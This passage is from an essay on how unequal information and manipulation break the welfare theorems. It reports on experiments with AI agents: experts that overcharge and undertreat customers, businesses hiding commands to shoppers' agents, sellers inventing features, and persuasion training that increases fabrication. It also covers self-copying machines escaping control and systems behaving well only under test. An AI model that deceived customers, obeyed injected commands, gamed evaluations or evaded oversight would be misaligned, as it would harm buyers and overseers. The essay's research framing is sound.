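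1. Sellers receive about $1,504 and buyers pay about $1,503. The price rises by more than the subsidy because a higher price draws out better cars, and buyers will pay more for those.
2. The transfers cancel out. Every extra dollar a seller receives comes from a buyer or a taxpayer.
3. About four more owners sell. Their cars were worth between $1,500 and $1,504 to them, so they hardly gain anything.
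4. In an ordinary market, an extra unit is also worth almost exactly its price to whoever buys it. A small subsidy would then produce no gain worth counting.
5. Here, the better cars raise the average quality. The average car is worth $3 more to its buyer, which adds up to about $3,000 over 1,000 cars.

Sellers gain about $4,000, taxpayers pay about $1,000, and buyers break even because they pay $3 more for cars worth $3 more. The net gain of about $3,000 is what the market had failed to produce. Each of the four extra cars is worth about $750 more to a buyer than to its owner, but the owner can't collect that $750 by selling, because buyers can't tell which cars are better. Average quality therefore acts like an externality, even though it depends on prices.

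The same reasoning applies to fire insurance. If insurers can't see how careful each household is, they base premiums on the average level of care, and no household has much reason to raise that average. Greenwald and Stiglitz suggest subsidizing goods that prevent losses, such as fire extinguishers, and taxing goods that cause losses, such as alcohol.

It applies to missing markets too. Suppose farmers can't insure against a bad year. A higher crop price in that year moves money from buyers to farmers, and a dollar may matter much more to a ruined farmer than to a buyer. The gains and losses in step 2 then no longer cancel in welfare terms. Each farmer's decision about how much to plant or store affects these prices slightly, but the farmer ignores the effect on other people's risks. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) had already made the case for such effects in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter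 when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*.

Unlike market power, the problem of unequal information doesn't fade as the number of traders grows. Each person moves the price less in a larger market, but that change affects proportionally more people.

### Exclusive contracts and real governments

Some markets with hidden information do pass the test. *General Competitive Analysis in an Economy with Private Information* (Prescott and Townsend 1983) studied people whose preferences change in ways that only they can observe, and proved that every competitive equilibrium is optimal given that limit. *Pareto Optima and Competitive Equilibria with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (Prescott and Townsend 1984) proved versions of both welfare theorems for moral hazard, in which insured people can secretly take less care. The contracts must be exclusive, so that a customer can't undo one by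 signing another elsewhere. The method did not extend to adverse selection, where people already know their own risk when they sign.

These results conflict less with those of Greenwald and Stiglitz than they first appear to. An insurer that could see everything its customers bought would give a discount to anyone who bought a fire extinguisher, and a government subsidy for extinguishers would add nothing. Greenwald and Stiglitz accept this. They think the practical question is whether insurers can monitor what each household buys or whether the government can more easily influence total purchases through taxes.

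Their result shows that a helpful tax almost always exists, but a government still has to find it and compensate the losers, and both are hard. A subsidy of $125 a car would bring all 1,500 cars to market at $2,000 each. If every owner paid a $125 tax to fund it, the owner of the best car would sell it for exactly what it was worth to her and end up $125 poorer. The owners who would have sold without the subsidy would gain $375 each and could easily compensate her, but the government can't verify what her car is worth. Greenwald and Stiglitz show that taxes on other goods can solve this in principle, if there are more goods to tax than kinds of people to compensate.

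They acknowledge other difficulties. Each of their examples has only one market flaw, and the policy advice is no longer simple when there are several. They also leave out politics, and concede that critics may therefore deny they have shown that an improvement is possible. But some policies need only modest information. To judge a tax on alcohol, a government might need to know little more than how the tax affects the total number of accidents.

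*The Revolution of Information Economics* notes that the second welfare theorem is in general false when information is imperfect, so a government can't count on reaching every efficient allocation just by redistributing endowments.

### AI experts with customers who can't judge them

A car buyer eventually discovers a lemon, but someone who pays a mechanic for a new gearbox may never learn whether the old one needed replacing. Economists call such services credence goods. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tests a market for them with four copies of GPT-5.1 as experts and four as customers.

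Each customer had either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the experts knew which. A treatment that solved either kind cost the expert 6, and one that solved only small problems cost 2. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stayed away received 1.6. Each expert announced a price for each treatment, and the customers then chose an expert or stayed away.

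With no rules, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. Customers who expect this have only an even chance of a cure, worth 5 on average, so they will pay at most 3 (prices are whole numbers). Each customer then expects to gain 2 and each expert 1, a total of 12. If experts are liable, meaning they must solve the problem, competition brings the price to 5. Each customer then gains 5 and each expert 1, a total of 24, which is the most this market can produce. The theory also predicts 24 if customers can verify which treatment they received, because an expert can then prove honest intentions by pricing both treatments to earn the same margin.

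When the agents met only once and had no rules, the market usually collapsed, much as Akerlof's did. Experts with no stated aim charged about 5 and 8, and no customers came. When experts were liable, every customer came, although selfish experts still overcharged them.

Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers came, but the fraud continued. The table covers markets without liability or verification. Reputation here means that a customer could recognize an expert from earlier rounds. Undertreatment is the share of treated big problems that got the cheap treatment. Efficiency is the gain compared with everyone staying away, as a percentage of the largest possible gain. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

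| Experts | Undertreatment | Undertreatment with reputation | Efficiency | Efficiency with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 13% | 14% |
| AI, no stated aim | 100% | 87% | 47% | 78% |
| AI told to maximize its own payoff | 100% | 100% | 50% | 19% |
| AI told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | 89% | 85% |
| AI told to maximize the joint payoff | 6% | 3% | 87% | 85% |

The efficiency figures for people are not directly comparable with the rest, because the human experts also had an outside payment to fall back on. If every big problem gets the cheap treatment, the whole market can expect to earn at most 12 a round, yet the two groups with dishonest AI experts and no reputation averaged about 15. Their customers must have had unusually many small problems, so some of the apparent effects of reputation on efficiency may be luck.

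The experts' instructions had a much clearer effect. Adding one sentence about fairness or the joint payoff nearly eliminated undertreatment, whereas reputation barely changed it. The customer agents also contributed to the poor results, because they mostly looked for low prices and didn't work out how those prices affected an expert's incentives. An expert who attracted any customers served about three per round, compared with 1.5 in the experiment with people. When selfish experts had reputations to protect, customers earned less on average than if they had stayed out of the market.

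Letting customers verify the treatment reduced undertreatment by human experts from 73 to 53 percent, but undertreatment by AI systems acting as experts with no stated aim stayed at 100 percent.

Honesty cost the experts money, though. Without verification, those told to maximize the joint payoff charged so little that they lost money, and those told to be fair roughly broke even when they had no reputation. A firm seeking a profit would have little reason to give its agent either instruction.

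### Markets where agents can ask questions

AI agents might reduce information asymmetries by asking more questions than a person has time for. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, ask them about prices and services, and pay for an order. The largest version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

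When the search tool gave each agent the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible outcome for customers. They did worse with an ordinary search tool, but usually still better than a buyer who chose the cheapest suitable menu without checking what else the business offered. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced customers' total gain by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

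The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose it 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever chose the third. This gave the quickest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If real customers' agents did the same, businesses would profit more from answering quickly than from improving their food. By contrast, a business's position in the search results made little difference to the strongest models.

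Some businesses included invented awards and reviews in their descriptions, or hid commands to the customer's agent there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but several weaker models sent every payment to the business that had hidden the commands. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Questions help most when the customer can check the answers. A diner will notice if the promised outdoor tables don't exist, but the customer of a dishonest expert may never find out that a cheaper treatment would have worked.

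### Buying an AI system that nobody can inspect

A company that buys an AI system faces a similar problem. It can test the system in a sample of situations, but it can't inspect how the system is disposed to behave in the rest. The customers in Erlei and Meub's experiment likewise never saw the sentence that made some experts honest and others dishonest.

Unlike the owner of a used car, an AI developer may not know the quality of its own product. Akerlof pointed out that trade doesn't collapse when both sides have the same estimate of quality, so shared ignorance need not stop people from buying AI systems. But it weakens the incentive to make them trustworthy. Suppose a trustworthy system is worth $100 to a customer and an untrustworthy one $40, and careful training adds $20 to the cost. If customers can't tell the difference, a careful developer gets the same price as a careless one and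 is $20 worse off. Developers therefore skip the careful training and sell systems worth $40, even though it would have produced a net gain of $40 on every sale.

The usual remedies work only under certain conditions. A safety certificate is informative only if it is harder for an untrustworthy system to earn than for a trustworthy one. An untrustworthy system that can recognize a test and behave well until it ends can earn the certificate just as easily. Liability brought every customer into the experimental market whatever the experts' aims, but the rules of the experiment enforced that liability. Erlei and Meub note that in practice it is often impossible to prove that an expert cheated.

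A seller could also publish the system's instructions. Erlei and Meub describe an earlier experiment by Erlei in which human experts could delegate their decisions to a language model with an objective that customers could see. Experts who cared about their customers used the visible objective to win business from selfish ones. When the objective was hidden, customers trusted the models less than they trusted human experts. Disclosure would work as well for a commercial AI system only if customers could confirm that the system had been given the published instructions and followed them.

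## A market in which machines copy themselves

A hidden flaw in an AI system does more harm if the system produces its own successors, because they can inherit it. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model a competitive economy in which machines copy themselves. They prove that unless people can read the machines' software perfectly, people consume nothing in the only stable equilibrium.

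Earlier warnings of this kind mostly lacked a formal model. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection favours AIs over humans, and Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) asked for a formal model like those of evolutionary biology and economics. In Ely and Szentes's model, machines work for profit-maximizing firms that take prices as given, and don't compete with people directly.

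### Goods, machines and electricity

Machines and electricity produce output, which can become either consumption goods or new machines. Each machine lasts one round. Suppose *H* million machines and *E* million units of electricity produce 4*HE*/(*H* + *E*) million units of output. One million units of electricity are available each round, so *E* = 1.

| Machines (millions) | Output | Output needed to replace the machines | Consumption |
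|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

People do best with a million machines. With three million, all the output goes into replacements. (The function omits one of the paper's regularity conditions, that the first sliver of each input is infinitely productive. Nothing below depends on it, and for machines it would conflict with the paper's assumption that one machine's output has an upper limit.)

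Each machine's software divides its output according to a fixed number *h*. The first *h* units go to copies of the machine, software included, and the rest becomes consumption goods. Firms decide how much electricity the machine gets and can unplug it. Ely and Szentes regard this control as the best case for humans.

In the efficient equilibrium, every machine has *h* = 1. Let a machine, a unit of electricity and a unit of goods each cost $1. A firm spends $2 on one machine and one unit of electricity, then sells one copy and one unit of goods for a total of $2, so it breaks even. Suppose a copying error produces a few machines with a different *h*. The equilibrium is stable if no variant multiplies faster than the ordinary machines, which exactly replace themselves.

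### Software that everyone can read

If buyers can read the software, each kind of machine has its own price, and every competitive equilibrium is efficient. Whether an equilibrium is stable depends on the prices of machines that nobody makes yet. Suppose an error produces a machine that makes 1.1 copies of itself. If all machines cost $1, a firm that runs this variant sells $1.10 worth of copies and $0.90 worth of goods. It earns as much as any other firm, so it has no reason to stop, and the variant spreads.

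But suppose machines that make more than one copy have a price of zero. A firm that got the variant free would pay $1 for electricity and earn only $0.90 from goods. No other amount of electricity would make the machine profitable, so the firm would leave it unplugged and the variant would die out. These prices make the efficient equilibrium stable.

### Software that nobody can read

If nobody can tell the machines apart, they all sell at the same price, like the used cars in Akerlof's market, and each gets the same amount of electricity. The variant then gains 10 percent on the ordinary machines every round. If it starts as one machine in a million, it matches their number after about 145 rounds, because 1.1 to the 145th power is about a million.

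How much people lose along the way depends on what firms do with the extra machines. If every machine stays in use with an equal share of the electricity, consumption is only 0.15 percent lower after 100 rounds, but it is 44 percent lower after 145 and 94 percent lower after 151. If firms can scrap surplus machines at no cost, the same variant lowers consumption by only about 10 percent. But a variant that makes 1.2 copies can displace it, and variants that make still more copies can displace that one in turn. By the time each machine makes two copies, consumption is down by 66 percent, and it falls to zero as the number of copies approaches four, the upper limit on one machine's output.

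The efficient equilibrium is therefore unstable. The economy has one other equilibrium, with three million machines whose software would turn all their output into copies, however much they made. Each machine has just enough electricity to make one copy. No variant can outgrow them, because no machine can produce more than one unit, and a variant that left some output for people would make less than one copy and die out. The price of both machines and electricity is zero.

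Hadfield and Koh describe Ely and Szentes's result as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem. The theorem assumes complete markets, but in this market nobody can buy a machine known to leave something for people.

### Noisy signals

Ely and Szentes consider the most realistic case to be an intermediate one, in which buyers see the number of copies a machine's parent made, plus or minus a random error of at most *a*. Ordinary machines make one copy, so their readings lie between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*. Suppose firms treat variants as harshly as possible and scrap every machine with a reading above that range. The number of variants that make *h* copies then changes each round by a factor of *h* times the chance that a variant's reading falls within the range.

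For example, suppose the error is at most 0.1 and its probability density falls linearly to zero at that value.

| Copies per round | Chance of an abnormal reading | Growth factor per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.00095 |

Firms eliminate the variant that makes 1.1 copies, but the variant that makes 1.01 spreads. Halving a variant's surplus copies halves its advantage but quarters the chance of an abnormal reading, so for small enough deviations the advantage is always larger than the penalty.

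The general proof takes one derivative. Let *G*(*x*) be the probability that the error is at most *x*, and *g*(*x*) its density. The growth factor is *h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*), which equals 1 when *h* = 1. As *h* rises, it changes at the rate

*G*(1 + *a* − *h*) − *h* × *g*(1 + *a* − *h*).

As *h* approaches 1 from above, the first term, the reproductive advantage, approaches 1. The second term, the penalty, approaches zero because the density is continuous and no error is larger than *a*. Therefore, however small *a* is, some variant with *h* slightly above 1 has a growth factor above 1. The machine-only equilibrium is stable for the same reason as before, so it is the only stable equilibrium.

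### How much time precision buys

The theorem gives no time scale. In the example, the fastest-growing variant gains about 0.5 percent a round and would need about 2,800 rounds to go from one in a million to parity. If the readings were ten times as precise, with errors of at most 0.01, it would gain only 0.005 percent a round and need about 276,000 rounds. At one round a day, that would take more than 750 years instead of less than eight. More precise readings therefore slow the variant's spread gradually, with perfect transparency as the limit, even though the theorem sharply distinguishes perfect from nearly perfect transparency.

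The theorem establishes that the efficient equilibrium can't survive every small error and that the machine-only equilibrium can, but it doesn't show how prices and production would move from one to the other.

### Checks that still catch small deviations

The proof works only if the noise is smooth. Suppose instead that all errors up to 0.1 in either direction are equally likely, so the density jumps to zero at the edges. The variant that makes 1.01 copies then gives an abnormal reading 5 percent of the time. If firms scrap every machine with an abnormal reading, that variant's growth factor is 1.01 × 0.95, or about 0.96, and no small variant can spread.

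Most measuring instruments probably have smooth errors, so this exception may seldom arise, but it suggests a requirement for inspection. The chance of catching a variant must not shrink faster than the variant's advantage. An exact count of the copies made by one randomly chosen machine in a hundred would meet this requirement, because it would catch even the smallest deviation 1 percent of the time. No variant could grow if firms scrapped all the copies of any machine that failed the count and kept using the noisy readings from the example to catch larger deviations.

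Ely and Szentes rule out such a check by assuming that every signal is noisy. This assumption is too pessimistic about counting how many machines there are, but it may be right about traits that nobody knows how to measure exactly. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures.

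Firms may also spend too little on verification. In Pinter's model, firms can pay for verification that makes their AI agents less inclined to divert computing capacity. If all firms verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the benefit. A small coordinated shift of spending from computing capacity to verification can still make people better off.

### Copies, originals and redesigns

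In the model, each machine loads its own code onto the new hardware, so errors pass from each machine to its copies, and nobody goes back to a clean version. As an account of copying errors, this omits an easy and effective remedy, because a real software company can keep the original. If firms restored every machine from it every 50 rounds, the variant that makes 1.1 copies would never exceed about 117 machines in a million. The firms would not have to understand the code, because they could compare a copy with the original bit by bit.

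The remedy is useless when the new system is supposed to differ from the old one. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that deliberately design their successors instead of changing through random errors. Without further assumptions, reproductive success need not increase over time in the model. But if deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's reproductive success, selection favours deception along with real capability.

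In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry thinks AI development resembles the breeding of domestic animals more than natural selection. People decide which systems to keep, and when a model behaves deceptively, its developer retrains it. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friederich doubt that a market, even a ruthless one, would favour selfish systems as long as intelligent planners do the selecting. They accept that AI systems reproducing without supervision could be very dangerous.

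The firms in Ely and Szentes's model are breeders too, since they choose which machines to buy and power, yet they still lose control. Human selection is therefore not enough to protect people if the breeders can't see small differences. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that developers may have to select for outward traits without understanding the mechanism, but notes that dog breeders did so for millennia. But dog breeders could correct a bad trait once they noticed it, and Ely and Szentes's model leaves out such correction. The case for domestication therefore depends mostly on people being able to retrain or recall machines, and on their noticing the problem in time to do so.

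Müller and his co-authors worry that AI systems could escape such control. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, but acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability. Copying whole systems may not be necessary. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, finds no suggestion in official reports that the AI agents behind the recent attack on the AI company Hugging Face made full copies of themselves. In his reading, ideas spread from agent to agent, and the deviant agents' successes helped them persuade others to join.

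### Selection in a small experimental market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a market can breed AI agents for a trait nobody wants. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their instructions, answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each earned 100 units of currency per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a copy of one of the five most profitable survivors, with the instructions reworded.

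In one version, agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they produced, and wrong answers cost nothing. Accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. In eight of the ten runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder. In another version, tokens were free but a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. When agents were replaced at random and there were no payments, accuracy ended at 67 percent. The agents never learned the payment rules or whether their answers were right, so they could not have adapted their own strategies.

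Selection can evidently change AI agents quickly without any of them aiming at the change. But accuracy collapsed in this experiment because the market didn't pay for it. The experiment therefore doesn't test Ely and Szentes's claim that their market, which does pay for consumption goods, fails because buyers can't detect small deviations. The experiment also copied agents automatically, with no one to step in when the answers got worse.

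### Contracts, rewards and mutual policing

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Marginal Revolution post about an early draft of Ely and Szentes's paper, suggested relaxing the assumption of constant returns to scale, since rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. Rising costs would limit the number of machines, but the fixed supply of electricity already does that, and a cost that fell equally on all machines would not stop a variant from outgrowing the rest.

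The post also proposed richer contracts between humans and machines. The machines in the model follow a fixed rule, so no reward could change what they do, but contracts might influence AI agents that respond to incentives. Pinter's agents do respond, because they value their firm's profit as well as a proxy score. When they divert capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. The remaining useful work then becomes more profitable, which gives the agents less reason to divert more. But Pinter holds the agents' objective fixed, which rules out selection for agents that care less about profit.

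Rewards can also influence which systems survive. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), alignment costs an AI system *c*, people give rewards worth *B*, and *r* measures how strongly those rewards favour aligned systems over self-directed ones. Selection favours alignment if *rB* is at least *c*. If the reward is worth twice the cost, *r* need only be at least one half, so people can make some mistakes. This is more hopeful than Ely and Szentes's theorem because systems are either aligned or self-directed, so none can deviate so slightly that it is rewarded just as an aligned one would be.

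Chassang removes human control and asks whether AI agents could police one another. In his model, agents that grow hops must trade with agents that grow barley to make beer. Each agent then sends some beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion, so generous agents grow more slowly. In simulations with language models, selfish agents soon displaced those that simply shared. Agents that also refused to trade with selfish ones kept humans supplied for longer but eventually collapsed too. The most durable agents shared beer and excluded others only while they were a large enough majority, which kept them from ruining themselves when outnumbered. All of this requires agents to read each other's governing principles before they trade, which Ely and Szentes's buyers cannot do.

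## When sellers can change what buyers want or believe

The first theorem takes each trader's ranking of bundles as given, even if a seller has just altered it, so Perrier's version adds a condition against manipulation. In Perrier's view, satisfying a want that somebody else induced is not the same as satisfying one that a person formed alone.

### Ana sees an advertisement

Suppose Ana again owns ten apples and Ben ten loaves. They would normally trade until each had five of both, for a utility of 25 each. But first Ben shows Ana an advertisement that makes her want bread more, so she spends 80 percent of her wealth on loaves instead of half. Her utility is now her apples multiplied by the fourth power of her loaves. Her extra demand raises the price of a loaf from one apple to 1.6. She sells eight apples for five loaves, which leaves her with the same amount of bread as she would have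 had without the advertisement, but three fewer apples. Ben ends up with eight apples and five loaves, and his utility is 40 instead of 25.

This allocation is efficient by Ana's new ranking, but not by her old one. If she gave Ben two loaves for two apples, she would have four apples and three loaves. That would raise Ben's utility from 40 to 42 and, by her old ranking, Ana's from 10 to 12. By her new ranking she would be worse off, so she refuses. Whether the exchange would make her better off depends on which ranking one uses, and the theorem gives no way to choose between them.

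It matters whether the advertisement changed her tastes or her beliefs. If it falsely claimed that bread prevents colds, one can ask what she would choose if she knew the truth. That question doesn't help if the advertisement only made her enjoy bread more, because she isn't mistaken about anything.

### Galbraith and Hayek

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought that rich economies depend on created wants, and in *The Affluent Society* (1958) he called this the dependence effect. In the chapter *The Dependence Effect*, he imagines a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the demons arrive on their own, it makes sense to produce what he craves. But if he cultivated them himself, and his efforts to satisfy them stir them up further, he might wonder whether he needs "more goods or fewer demons". The principle behind the story,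 which Lipton quotes in *The Mythology of Affluence*, is that a person's urgent wants "must be original with himself". Galbraith concluded that producing more private goods was no longer urgent, and that public services deserved more of a rich country's resources.

Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that production creates many of the wants it satisfies but denied that this makes those wants unimportant. He argued that hardly any wants beyond food, shelter and sex are innate. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and schools deliberately teach children to like literature, so if wants created this way were unimportant, all art would be worthless.

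This shows that a learned want can be worth satisfying, so we can't dismiss a want because of its origin. But it doesn't explain how to distinguish a taste for Jane Austen from a craving for cigarettes. We could ask whether people are glad to have acquired the want, but a good enough persuader could influence that answer too.

Hayek also denied that a producer can determine what people want, because each firm's advertising is one influence among many, rivals try to win its customers away, and people learn from one another. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if producers really could decide what consumers will want. The dispute therefore depends partly on how persuasive sellers are, which researchers can measure. The argument about rivals also has a gap, since competing bakeries disagree about whose bread Ana should buy but all gain if she wants more bread.

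### Why honest sellers may lose

George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that competition itself favours sellers who exploit people's weaknesses. If exploiting a weakness is profitable, some seller will do it, and sellers who refrain will lose business to those who don't.

Suppose a gym costs $40 a month per member to run. An honest gym charges $40. A rival makes membership hard to cancel and collects an average of $15 a month in charges that people don't foresee, so it can advertise a price of $25 and still break even. Customers leave the honest gym, which must copy its rival or close. Neither gym earns unusual profits, but somebody who values membership at $30 a month now joins and pays $40 on average. Warning customers about the charges may not win them back, because a customer who understands the warning can join the rival for $25 and cancel on time.

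*A market is a neural network* extends the worry to products. It describes the market as a search for whatever people can be led to demand most, whether or not it is good for them. For most of the past few centuries the search found things like better clothes and shelter, and the author thinks it has more recently found the infinite scroll.

Experiments with AI sellers support the point about competition. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, gave language models real product catalogues and had them write listings as merchants. The models rarely invented features when their product was distinctive, but did so far more often when rivals sold nearly the same thing. Under pressure to win sales, they invented 63 to 80 percent of the features they added, depending on the model, despite instructions to be honest. AI shoppers offered little protection,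 since each of the four models tested preferred a listing padded with invented features to an honest one at least 80 percent of the time.

### Moloch's Bargain

The best-known experiment on this problem, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on an audience's choices. The models pitched electronics sold on Amazon, wrote campaign statements for real candidates, and wrote social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them.

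El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. The first taught a model to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred, and the second also taught it to predict what the audience thought of each message. They instructed the models to stay truthful. After training, GPT-4o compared new messages with the source material and flagged problems. The table gives results for the second method.

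| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Messages flagged as false or misleading, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also rose, from 27 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 percent for Llama.

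The gains also held with human participants, who were shown pairs of sales pitches and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent.

The paper's summary makes the side effects sound larger than they are. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The first means a model won 56.3 percent of comparisons instead of half. The second is an increase from 2.3 to 2.6 percent in the table, or about three more pitches in a thousand. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two of those checks the deceptive share was the same before and after training. The rise in Qwen's false social media posts is much more convincing, because their share nearly tripled and hardly varied between checks.

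El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of short biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populism again increased on average. False claims in campaign statements did not increase, and posts encouraging harmful behaviour became slightly less common. The simulated customers never received the product, so they could not discover a lie and stop buying.

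### Later experiments

A year later, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in a setting where invented evidence is easier to detect. An AI prosecutor argued cases from London's historical criminal court before an AI juror, using a fixed list of evidence. The researchers rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for changing the juror's mind. When the juror began with a 10 percent belief in conviction, the smallest model raised that belief by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. The same model invented about one piece of evidence per case before training and more than six afterwards.

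Honest logical argument was also associated with success, so the reward encouraged persuasion whether or not it was honest. Some of the fabrications weren't deliberate, since training made the models worse at recognizing their own fabrications. But even after the researchers taught the models to recognize fabrications almost perfectly, the models used misleading or coercive tactics about as often as before.

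Penalizing such tactics worked better, cutting them by more than half. But persuasion then improved by only about a quarter, compared with about three quarters for the smallest model without the penalty. The penalty also required a judge who could compare every claim with the evidence, which a customer or regulator usually can't do.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that bid for contracts, reviewed the results and revised their own instructions instead of receiving further training. In the version that permitted deception, one model's win rate rose from 12 to 56 percent after a single revision, and it lied more. But even without permission, all six models had lied in at least 84 percent of sessions before revising anything. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents refine their lies than that competition makes honest agents lie.

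Other results suggest that a seller's incentive to deceive customers doesn't always lead its AI agent to lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested customer-service agents on cases where the company owed the customer something, such as a refund. The researchers first checked that each agent knew what the customer was owed, then gave it a private business reason to refuse. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied about half the time. In small training experiments with open models, rewards that favoured the company did not significantly increase lying, and training for honesty reduced it.

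### How far AI can move people

The largest study of AI persuasion concerns political opinions, which are closer to beliefs than to tastes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with one of 19 models. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. Training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51 percent, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

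*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The advantage came largely from speed and volume. When the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as a person's, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

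These results weaken Hayek's case but don't overturn it. A 13-point shift is far from determining what somebody believes, and more than half of the earlier effect faded within a month. Each conversation also had only one persuader, so the experiments don't show how much rivals arguing opposite sides would offset each other. But Ben could profit from changing Ana's wants without determining them.

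Flattery may be harder for competition to correct than lying. Customers may leave when they discover that a seller invented a product feature, but they tend to enjoy flattery, which gives them a reason to stay. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering, and partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Earlier research, cited in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, had found that training on people's preferences can reward agreement over accuracy.

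### Remedies

Disclosure works best when a single number can show what the seller is hiding. If the law made the gym advertise its average total cost of $40, its honest rival could compete. Disclosure is harder to apply to a conversation. When told to use facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. A buyer who is told that the speaker is an AI working for the seller still doesn't know which of those claims to doubt. Limiting the length and speed of messages would reduce the AI's advantage, but would also deprive buyers of useful information.

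A marketplace could punish false claims without checking them itself. Yang and colleagues propose lowering a seller's rating when buyers complain more often than they would by mistake about an honest seller. The penalty is heavier for well-rated sellers, because buyers scrutinize them less. In simulations, honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 91 percent under a strong flat penalty. The penalty reduced the sales of dishonest AI merchants, but it hardly changed what they wrote until the researchers added a note after each fall in rating, prompting them to reconsider their recent behaviour. Complaints can reveal that a waterproof jacket leaks, but not that a seller has changed a buyer's tastes, because once Ana has come to love bread she has nothing to complain about.

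A duty of loyalty, like the one a trustee owes a beneficiary, would require an AI adviser to put its user's interests first, so it could not secretly work for a seller. But a company's own sales agent openly works for the seller, and a duty of honesty may be the most one can ask of it. Loyalty also doesn't settle which of Ana's rankings an adviser should serve, and an adviser that can persuade her can shape the wants it is supposed to satisfy.

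One could instead judge outcomes by what people would want if they were fully informed. This standard works well for a false claim about colds. But someone has to choose which facts to present, and supplying facts was the most persuasive strategy in the study of political opinions.

Judging by earlier preferences avoids that problem but treats every acquired taste as suspect, including a taste for Jane Austen. It would also mean pressing Ana to exchange two loaves for two apples when she no longer wants to. A tax on Ben's advertisement raises the same difficulty, because the government can't measure the harm without choosing which preferences to judge by.

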